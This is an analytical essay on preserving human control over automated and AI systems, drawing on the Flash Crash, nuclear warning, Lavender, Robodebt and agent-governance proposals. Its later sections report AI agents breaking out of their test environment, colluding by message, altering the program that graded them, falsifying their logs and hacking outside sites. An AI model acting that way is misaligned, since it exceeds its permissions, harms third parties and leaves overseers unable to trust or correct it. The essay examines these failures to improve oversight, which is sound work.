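A service that keeps the system for now may also find it harder to give up later. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a causal chain proposed by Subramanyam Sahoo in 2026, in which human inefficiency leads people to delegate more, which weakens their abilities and so makes resistance less and less possible. Each year of delegation would lower n in the formula, and perhaps raise t if the remaining instructors are out of practice.

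Researchers could test this by having the ambulance service switch off its system for a quiet hour each month, with extra staff standing by, and recording what share of calls its regular dispatchers handled. If the share fell from 60% to 25% over three years, dependence would be growing, even if the contract gave the service the right to switch the system off. The service could also test whether another supplier's system could take over within a day. If organisations withdrew an AI system and recovered, that would be evidence against irreversibility, and the longer they managed without it, the stronger the evidence.

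Whole societies are harder to test because nobody can switch off an economy for an hour. Researchers could still measure whether strikes, elections and boycotts influence institutions as much as they used to. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the theory of gradual disempowerment assumes institutions already serve people well enough for such corrections to work, and that this assumption needs proper measurement. Without a baseline, it would be hard to distinguish a decline in people's influence from the usual difficulty of influencing a government.

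Keeping the ability to return to human decisions costs money even when nobody uses it. At $60,000 a year each, the 30 missing dispatchers would cost the ambulance service $1.8 million a year. A public service without competitors can choose to pay that. A bank needs its human reviewers to keep that ability, but if a rival has dismissed its reviewers, the bank has a reason to do the same unless a regulator makes both keep them.

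## Whether limits set in advance can preserve control

The banks' reviewers and the ambulance service's dispatchers are expensive because they have to be ready to judge decisions as they arise. The strongest reply to the argument is that people can instead decide beforehand what a system may do and when it must stop. The river authority, for example, could fit its gates with a mechanism that stops them from releasing more than 400 cubic metres of water a second, whatever the software recommends. Nobody would then have to evaluate the nightly figure or be on duty when it arrives.

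Limits set in advance are permissions, thresholds and automatic stops that people fix before a system acts. Their defenders can accept that people are slow and often follow bad advice, because people exercise control when they write the rule. With an automatic stop, only the mechanism has to respond within the intervention window.

### What a limit needs in order to work

The river authority first has to foresee the dangerous situations. Its cap on water releases protects the town on most nights. But if a storm fills the reservoir, water may run over the top of the dam and destroy it, and the cap would block the release that could prevent this. People can avoid some of these surprises by tying a limit to the harm rather than its cause. An alarm that goes off when the river is too high works whether the cause is heavy rain, melting snow or a software error nobody imagined.

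The trigger must also be measurable, such as "stop when the river reaches three metres". If the rule is "stop when the release is dangerous", somebody still has to judge the danger at the time.

The stop then has to take effect in time. If the gates take an hour to close and water takes two hours to reach the town, a warning from a gauge in the town comes about three hours too late. The authority could use a forecast instead, but forecasts are less certain than gauge readings and will cause more unnecessary stops.

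Finally, someone must be able to revise the rule, for instance when the town spreads onto the flood plain. But whoever can tighten a limit can usually also loosen it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. A delay before any change takes effect would give the river authority similar protection.

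### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the journalist Kevin Drum (2010), it traced the plunge to one firm's attempt to protect itself against falling prices. The firm was selling about $4 billion of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

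According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm was limited to selling at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them, partly to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that other trading contributes B contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m more times within the minute. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

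B + 0.09(1 + m)V

With five resales per contract, volume settles at about 2.2 times B, but with more than about ten, it keeps growing. The algorithm stays within its 9% limit in both cases.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop-loss orders sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME designed the pause to break such a cascade by giving new orders time to arrive, according to FIA, a futures industry association. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, while the firm's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), told the US Senate that the E-mini rose by more than 40 points, or about 3.8%, in the three minutes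 after trading resumed.

CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' slides from that month (SEC and CFTC, 2010) also show the rebound starting with the pause. Prices might have recovered anyway, and the number of orders waiting in the market remained much lower than before. But no trader could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. The pause helped because people had decided beforehand to stop trading briefly after a sudden fall of this kind.

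The safeguard covered only one market. According to testimony from CME Group, the E-mini stopped falling at once, but share prices continued their steep decline because the share market had no equivalent safeguard. Many trading firms had also set their own systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Those stops made sense for each firm, but when many took effect together, they removed buyers from the market, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. AI agents with separately designed limits could fail in the same way.

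A month later the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause in the E-mini had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news.

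### Circuit breakers for the whole market

US exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt the entire stock market after a large fall. The exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and revised the thresholds several times before finding good ones.

The first halt came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow Jones index had fallen by 350 points. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and prices quickly fell far enough to trigger the next halt, according to the staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The rule counted points instead of percentages, so it became stricter as the market rose. A 350-point fall is 17.5% of an index at 2,000 but was only 4.5% of the Dow that day. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) explains that by 2010 the rule required a 10% fall, which the Flash Crash did not reach. The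 economist Scott Bauguess calls the triggers too tight in 1997 and too loose in 2010.

In 2012 the exchanges switched to the broader S&P 500 and lowered the thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day. The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread:

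| Date | Start of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and a regulator that share responsibility for the rule, with large trading firms as advisers, so it was partly judging its own work. According to Investment Executive, a study by the exchanges' trade group also found that returns stabilised after the halts, but that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Critics quoted by Fortune fear that a known threshold encourages nervous investors to sell before the market reaches it. Whether the halts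 helped remains unsettled, because there was no identical market without halts for comparison.

The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most of the companies in the index had begun trading normally. A precisely defined trigger can therefore fire on incomplete information. The working group considered this problem and recommended no change.

The exchanges run industry-wide tests of the halts several times a year. A proposal before the SEC in early 2022 would also require them to analyse every halt and recommend improvements. The exchanges were able to learn from a rule that was first too tight and then too loose because the market survived both mistakes.

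### Prepared nuclear options

Nobody can improve a rule for nuclear war by trial and error. American planners can spend years preparing options that the president could choose from in an attack, working out the targets, the weapons for each, the likely damage and whether a strike would be lawful. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Once the military has detected and assessed an attack, the president may have ten minutes or less to choose. Ronald Reagan, who expected to have six minutes, wondered in his memoirs how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

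Planners can estimate in advance what each strike option would destroy, but they cannot know whether a future warning will be real, what the other side will intend, or whether striking back would end the war or widen it. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found within minutes that no missiles were coming.

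A rule to launch automatically on warning would have had a measurable trigger that day, but the trigger would have been a false alarm. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, the system raises 101 alarms, and only one is real. An automatic launch rule would almost certainly start a war by mistake long before a real attack came, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

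Governments have therefore wanted people to stay involved at the moment of use. Rosenbacke and colleagues list one safeguard that requires two officers to turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. It prevents a lone officer from launching a missile, but it does not require a second person to approve the decision to strike, which in the United States the president can make alone.

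In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither pledge provides for inspections. The 2022 pledge is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the leader. A country could keep to the 2024 wording while AI assessed the warning, ranked the options and recommended one to a leader with six minutes to decide. The leader would still have formal authority over the decision but little chance to assess the evidence behind it.

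### Moving human judgement to the design stage

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro argues that people overrate human judgement at the moment a military system is used. He considers last-minute human overrides the least reliable way to correct the system's errors.

In Santoro's example, soldiers or a drone find a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van may be carrying explosives or a family. Any way of deciding whether to fire must trade the risk of missing an attack against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders should settle that trade-off beforehand, based on doctrine, law and the rules of engagement, and build it into the system. A tired soldier with seconds to decide and no extra information is unlikely to make the trade-off better. People would still monitor the system for signs that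 it was failing as a whole. He notes that the US military's directive on autonomous weapons leaves room for this because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying when people must exercise it.

Critics object that combat is too varied for designers to foresee. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a soldier under stress will probably not do better. This is a good reply if the model and the soldier have the same information and have to choose immediately. But a soldier who realises he doesn't understand the situation may be able to hold fire or radio for help. If he makes a mistake, it usually affects one van, while a design error recurs wherever the army uses the system.

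Suppose a system flags 95% of hostile vans and 1% of harmless ones. In a province where one van in 20 is hostile, about 83% of the flagged vans are hostile. If the army moves the system to a province where one van in 2,000 is hostile, fewer than 5% of the flagged vans are. The design and error rates are the same, but almost every strike hits the wrong people. The system flags about 105 vans in every 10,000 instead of 570, so an overseer who watched only the number of strikes might think things were improving. To notice the problem, she would have to find out who was in the vans, which armies may learn late or not at all.

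Designers who foresaw this failure could prevent it by restricting the system to provinces with similar conditions. A ceasefire announced an hour ago would be harder to account for in advance, and it changes how much harm a strike would do. Santoro's argument is most convincing for situations that recur often and leave almost no time, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles. He claims that human overrides are the least reliable safeguard but offers no data on how often they help or fail.

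### Permissions for AI agents

Companies that use AI agents have begun to apply the same idea by limiting what an agent may do and requiring approval only for the most consequential steps. Singapore's media and digital regulator, IMDA, set out this approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government launched on 22 January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

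The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest documentation may not need to search the web. Organisations should also make agents follow set procedures where possible, and be able to take them offline. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

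Limits set in advance are attractive mainly because they let people concentrate on fewer decisions. If only 80 of the bank's 2,000 daily lending decisions need approval, its five reviewers can spend half an hour on each instead of 72 seconds.

However, an agent can do something consequential through a series of small steps. Suppose an organisation requires approval for payments above $10,000. An agent that pays a supplier in 12 instalments of $9,000 spends $108,000 without asking anyone. The agent need not be trying to avoid the limit, since the supplier may prefer instalments. A cap on total daily spending would catch this if the payments all fell on one day.

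Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. If an AI agent at the health ministry moves one patient's maternity appointment to another hospital, somebody can move it back, so the change wouldn't seem to need approval. But once the agent has moved 3,000 appointments, the first hospital's maternity ward may have closed and its midwives may have found other jobs.

In the May 2026 version, IMDA advises organisations to block a forbidden tool rather than just tell an agent not to use it. It describes how Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, lets an agent run its payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The transfer limit caps how much money the company can lose, but it does not show whether the right employees received the right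 amounts.

IMDA also suggests that organisations block an agent's action by default when nobody is available to approve it, which works only where doing nothing is safe. To detect rubber-stamping, organisations can track how long reviewers take and how often they overrule an agent. These are useful warning signs, though a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate.

Limits set in advance preserve control only if the agent stays within them. During the break-in that began at OpenAI in July 2026, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. When OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had set up, they built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a separate monitoring system, never the agent itself, to record what an agent did. IMDA acknowledges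 that organisations cannot anticipate every risk, and recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards.

### A named owner for each decision

The permissions a company sets for its agents do not determine who decides to build or release the underlying model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures for those decisions, the first of which is a named owner.

Before acting on a decision, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop and undo it. The laboratory would later add what happened. The records would cover more than release, which is only the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and would include earlier ones such as which incidents to class as minor. The public would see a summary with the name of the decision's owner. Only an outside supervisor would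 see who had objected, which would protect junior staff.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar register for AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. It would stop on that date unless somebody renewed it. An expiry date is an unusually robust limit because it works even if nobody foresees how the agent might go wrong, although people could start renewing agents out of habit.

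### An outside supervisor who can stop the work

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose also giving evaluators independent funding and the power to stop certain actions. The laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that none paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

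The supervisor could stop only actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents act outside their test environment. The supervisor would not report to the laboratory's chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension.

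They take bank supervision as their model but acknowledge that it can fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Like the ambulance service's director, a supervisor may hesitate because stopping something important also does harm.

### Two clocks and review debt

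Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish two figures for each new generation of models, the time to build it and the time to check it. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

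Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has adequately assessed the important problems of the last one. Avoiding this debt does not require checking to be faster than building. Suppose each generation raises 12 serious questions and reviewers settle eight of them before the next arrives. After five generations, 20 questions remain open, and some of them concern models that helped build the current one.

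A completion rule sets the actual limit, while the clocks only show the pressure. Under this rule, a laboratory states in advance what it must finish before taking the next major step. If a laboratory could release a model every 10 weeks but had to complete a 16-week review between releases, it would release about three models a year instead of five. Because no laboratory wants to wait alone, Rosenbacke and colleagues would make the rule binding only once a set number of laboratories had signed up. For now, they ask each laboratory only to publish its figures and its rule, which it can do without the others.

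They expect laboratories to manipulate the clocks, for instance by starting the building clock late, and want the supervisor to keep the raw logs. They also warn that neither clock measures safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. A rule still requires judgement, because somebody has to define the trigger, measure it and verify that a laboratory has crossed it. The rule disrupts safe work if the threshold is too low and allows dangerous work if the threshold is too high.

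A contract may also fail because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move its work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight will need legislation. Even with legislation, the supervisor would depend on the laboratory for access, and on experts who had worked for a laboratory or hoped to. The scheme also assumes that people can technically stop the system. When a system acts faster than people can respond, Rosenbacke and colleagues treat letting it run as an irreversible decision that should not be taken unless two people approve it beforehand.

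The independent body does not exist, and the paper reports no trial of the scheme. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, including circuit breakers and quarantine, but presents them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if laboratories adopt it. The completion rule still looks promising because it requires the laboratory to wait rather than react quickly. Its main weakness is that a review with contents fixed beforehand covers only the questions somebody thought to include.

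### Bad strategies within the limits

A bad strategy can consist entirely of permitted actions. In 2010, an algorithm selling E-mini futures helped cause a crash while following its rule to sell at 9% of recent trading volume. The rule did not cover whether selling $4 billion of futures that afternoon was sensible.

Suppose the economy ministry lets an AI system run its battery programme within a fixed budget, in approved towns and with no contract longer than two years. If the plan involves 20 decisions with three permitted choices each, the system can choose from 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, plans. The limits exclude the disasters officials thought of, but the remaining plans range from excellent to useless. Officials would already have to know what makes a battery plan good to write a rule that allowed only the good ones.

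They could also set a trigger based on results, such as stopping the programme if costs run 20% over budget. That would help with problems that appear early. But it could also stop a good factory, which may run over budget in its first year, and it would not stop a factory that nobody needs if that factory opened on time and at the planned cost.

The two-year limit on contracts would preserve some ability to enforce an alternative. But the officials would still need evidence that the programme was failing, and somebody able to argue for a better one.

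## Four cases tested against the conditions

The dam, the ambulance service and the two banks are invented, so it is easy to see what is missing in each. In real cases, several things tend to go wrong together, and the people who know most about them often have something to lose by disclosing them. Four documented cases show which ability failed, when it failed, and whether people lost it because a system was too hard to judge or too fast to stop.

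### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him how the army had used a system called Lavender after the war began in October 2023. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

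A person still had to approve each target. One officer said he gave each about 20 seconds and reviewed dozens a day. He mostly checked that the target was a man, since the officers assumed the armed groups had no women. The army did not require them to read the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had picked somebody. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. Staff had checked a few hundred names by hand, and roughly two weeks into the war the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists.

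Among men, a check of the target's sex has an h − a of zero. It approves every militant and every man whom Lavender has confused with one. If a tenth of 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people, and the check would have approved every man among them. (Lavender marked far more people than the army attacked, so this is not an estimate of deaths.)

The Israeli army denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. That requirement and the officers' account could both be true, because an army can require careful examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. But the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its review records, so outsiders cannot tell how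 common the 20-second approvals were. The 20-second figure in *Signals in the Noise* matches the officers' account too closely to count as separate confirmation.

If the officers are right, reviewers could not properly assess the evidence because there were too many targets, not because Lavender's choices were beyond human judgement. Before the war, the officers said, approving a strike on an individual had involved a long process of cross-checking, so a trained person with enough time could judge a name. Commanders had chosen the higher volume, and the officers described constant pressure to produce more targets. Automation bias may have made matters worse, but even an officer without it would have learned very little in 20 seconds.

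The commanders seem to have kept control over the system as a whole, because they had sampled its output, learned its error rate and accepted it. This is close to what Santoro recommends when he moves human judgement to the design stage. It also makes them responsible for accepting one wrong name in ten. The officer who approved the names had formal authority over each strike but almost no effective control over whether it hit the right person, so he is a good candidate for the moral crumple zone.

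Reviewers can catch such errors when they look at the material. In *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (2025), Biesecker, Mednick and Burke of the Associated Press describe an Israeli intelligence officer who found that a system had wrongly flagged school pupils as possible militants. The only evidence was an exam list, a spreadsheet called "finals" with at least 1,000 names. The officer's account is also anonymous, but it suggests what the shorter check would miss, because every boy on the list would have passed it.

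### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed even though its software was simple. The EDPS paper left open whether the staff who sent the debt notices had real control. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gave a fuller answer in its July 2023 report.

The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much in every fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she has no work, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Her yearly income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. The software counts $500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, or $6,500 altogether, and she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

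Anyone can find the mistake with simple arithmetic. The law was clear too, because it based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department pointed this out in December 2014, before the scheme started. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless omitted the legal problem and misled ministers.

The department kept receiving warnings. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about what the scheme was doing to people. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted his rulings for the people concerned, did not appeal, and went on using averages for everybody else. An appeal would have produced a public judgment, and without one other recipients had no easy way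 to learn that he had rejected the method. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion as the department's lawyers had in 2014, and the department left the firm's advice in draft.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning, as it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court. More than 430,000 Australians had received unlawful debt notices, as the minister noted in *Speech by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

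People in the department had the evidence and understood it. Ministers also had the means of enforcement, since they could have ended the scheme at any time. Challenge failed because objections either reached people who could ignore them or settled one person's debt without changing the rule. The Cabinet also lacked the evidence, because officials had not passed on the advice.

Automation increased the damage. Before the scheme, staff checked discrepancies by asking employers for payslips, and the department sent about 20,000 letters a year. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 a week, far too many for staff to investigate this way. But volume does not explain why the scheme lasted, because a department that sent ten letters a year on the same unlawful basis and treated objections the same way could have continued for just as long.

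Robodebt doesn't contradict the argument, because AI need not be the only thing that can take control away. But it calls for caution in reading the next two cases. An institution can lose control of software that a schoolchild could check, so when a failure involves an advanced AI system, that is weak evidence that the system's strategies were too hard to evaluate or its decisions too fast.

### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

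In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and the agents had found flaws in the software meant to isolate them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them.

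The attack came at the end of two months of signs. OpenAI set out the sequence in its technical report of August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get around network restrictions and begin leaving one another messages |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices this and the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
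| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken over a shared system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the evaluations |
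| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

OpenAI's own agents were responsible for the attack, but on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

The agents did much of the work of the intrusion within 13 hours, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. A company that first learned of the problem on 11 July would have had no time to convene a committee. But OpenAI had 46 days between the internal team's observation in late May and the break-in, and 14 days after the alert in June, so the agents' speed does not explain why it failed to act in time. Its response time, counted from 26 May to the stop on 20 July, was 55 days.

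The delay came after staff had noticed the signs. When responders dealt with the outage on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' messages or did not see why they mattered, although another team had watched agents exchange them in May. This resembles the dam case, where the engineer who saw the error had no way to raise it with the director who could act, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone on the May team objected. On 27 June, by contrast, the responders had the alert, had traced it to the right evaluation and could have stopped the run, but they judged that it could continue.

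That judgement is easy to criticise in hindsight. The run was a test of hacking, so some hacking was to be expected, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms. If 99 in 100 are, stopping every run that triggers one would waste a great deal of work. Still, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

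OpenAI's staff could have understood only part of what the agents were doing, and only slowly. Reading the 70,000 messages and files alone, at one every ten seconds, would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The records of the agents' reasoning were much longer. METR's investigators had about 1,300 of these records and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated. The agents' work was therefore hard to evaluate, but staff did not need to understand the agents' plans to stop them. They only needed to know that agents without permission to use the internet were using it, and a team at OpenAI knew that in May.

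Enforcement worked better, though imperfectly. On 5 July, within a day of the outage, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, but its repairs did not hold, and agents were back on the internet the day after the evaluations resumed. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down what the agents had built and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models. Six days later, they found one they had missed and shut it down.

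METR's inquiry doesn't independently confirm this timeline. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their remit covered the agents' behaviour from late June to 13 July, and excluded the May incidents and OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR explicitly said its inquiry was not a full investigation of root causes. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of who at the company knew what, and when.

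Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it showed more than OpenAI had reported. If they are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests, though they found no sign that the probing in May had led to a breach.

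### The UN panel's reading of the incident

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines "loss of control" as people's inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's July report had not formally defined the term.

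The panel's definition depends heavily on the word "reliably", as did the definition by Chin and colleagues. OpenAI did stop its agents once it decided to. But it had also constrained them on 5 and 6 July, and they were out again by the 8th, which is hard to call reliable. The panel's definition covers that failure, but it is less helpful for the weeks before, when OpenAI could have stopped the run and the people with the power to do so didn't know they needed to.

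The brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Better engineering can fix the first two. Response depends on who learns of an alert and what they are allowed to do about it, which OpenAI could get wrong even with perfect software.

The panel's deeper worry is that training can give agents goals of their own, which they then pursue while hiding what they do. It therefore insists that the problem is "not only a question of speed", since agents might one day understand the safeguards and plan around them. That would be the worst kind of evaluability failure, because the evidence would mislead the people who read it. The falsified records in July showed traces of this. But the agents were mainly trying to deceive the program that graded them,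 and OpenAI's monitoring still raised the alarm in both June and July, so concealment does not explain why the company took 55 days.

OpenAI and the panel also disagree about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. It says the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, answers that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. Both can be right, since the swarm may have been a rare event while the habit behind it, cheating on a test, is common. OpenAI itself says that habit is present in all current frontier language models.

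### Stopping an attack before understanding it

Hugging Face did better than OpenAI with far less time. According to the blogger Dubach, the agents entered its live systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. He counts 17,613 recorded actions in Hugging Face's account of the campaign. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed about 147 hours to read them.

The company didn't try to read them all first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it contained what it called an attack by an autonomous AI agent before it knew whose agent it was. Cutting off an intruder is reasonable whoever it is, so Hugging Face could act first and investigate later. The people who saw the evidence also worked for the company that owned the systems, and nobody there had a reason to let the intruder continue. OpenAI's staff did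 have a reason to let it continue, because stopping the run meant losing the evaluation.

This was only a partial success, because the agents had already copied four private code repositories and some internal data. The attack may also have been fading. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that activity on the message board dropped sharply late on the 13th. Hugging Face deserves credit for noticing and acting within two days, but it is unclear how much more the agents would have done if it had waited until the 15th.

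Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 is a clearer example of a person overruling a machine in minutes. He was the officer on duty when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The ground radars also showed nothing, and he did not much trust the new satellites, which had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. He had evidence from outside the system and knew enough about its subject to doubt it. Lavender's reviewers said they had no time to use such evidence or knowledge. But Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure, so his being right was partly luck.

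### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another of OpenAI's internal agents, which was researching public spending on medicine, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had first failed to get unpublished data from a different agency. It read some internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

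Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in, and the government learned of it only when OpenAI sent an email on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and much of the press counted this as 84 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the dates as 18 June and 10 September, but the first is the American date and the second the Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November, puts the break-in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, just under 83 days later.

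According to the documents, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to learn of the incident, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The email sat in a public inbox for about a day and a half, until Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, made its daily check. The agency then took a little over four days to confirm the flaw and take the site offline.

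The volume of runs partly explains the first 54 days. An agent can finish a break-in before a person has read its first action, and with billions of runs, people at OpenAI could have read only a tiny fraction of them. An automatic limit on which sites an agent may access, or an automatic alarm when it goes beyond them, would have suited this case better than a human reviewer. The Australian government's systems should also have detected an intruder. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why they hadn't.

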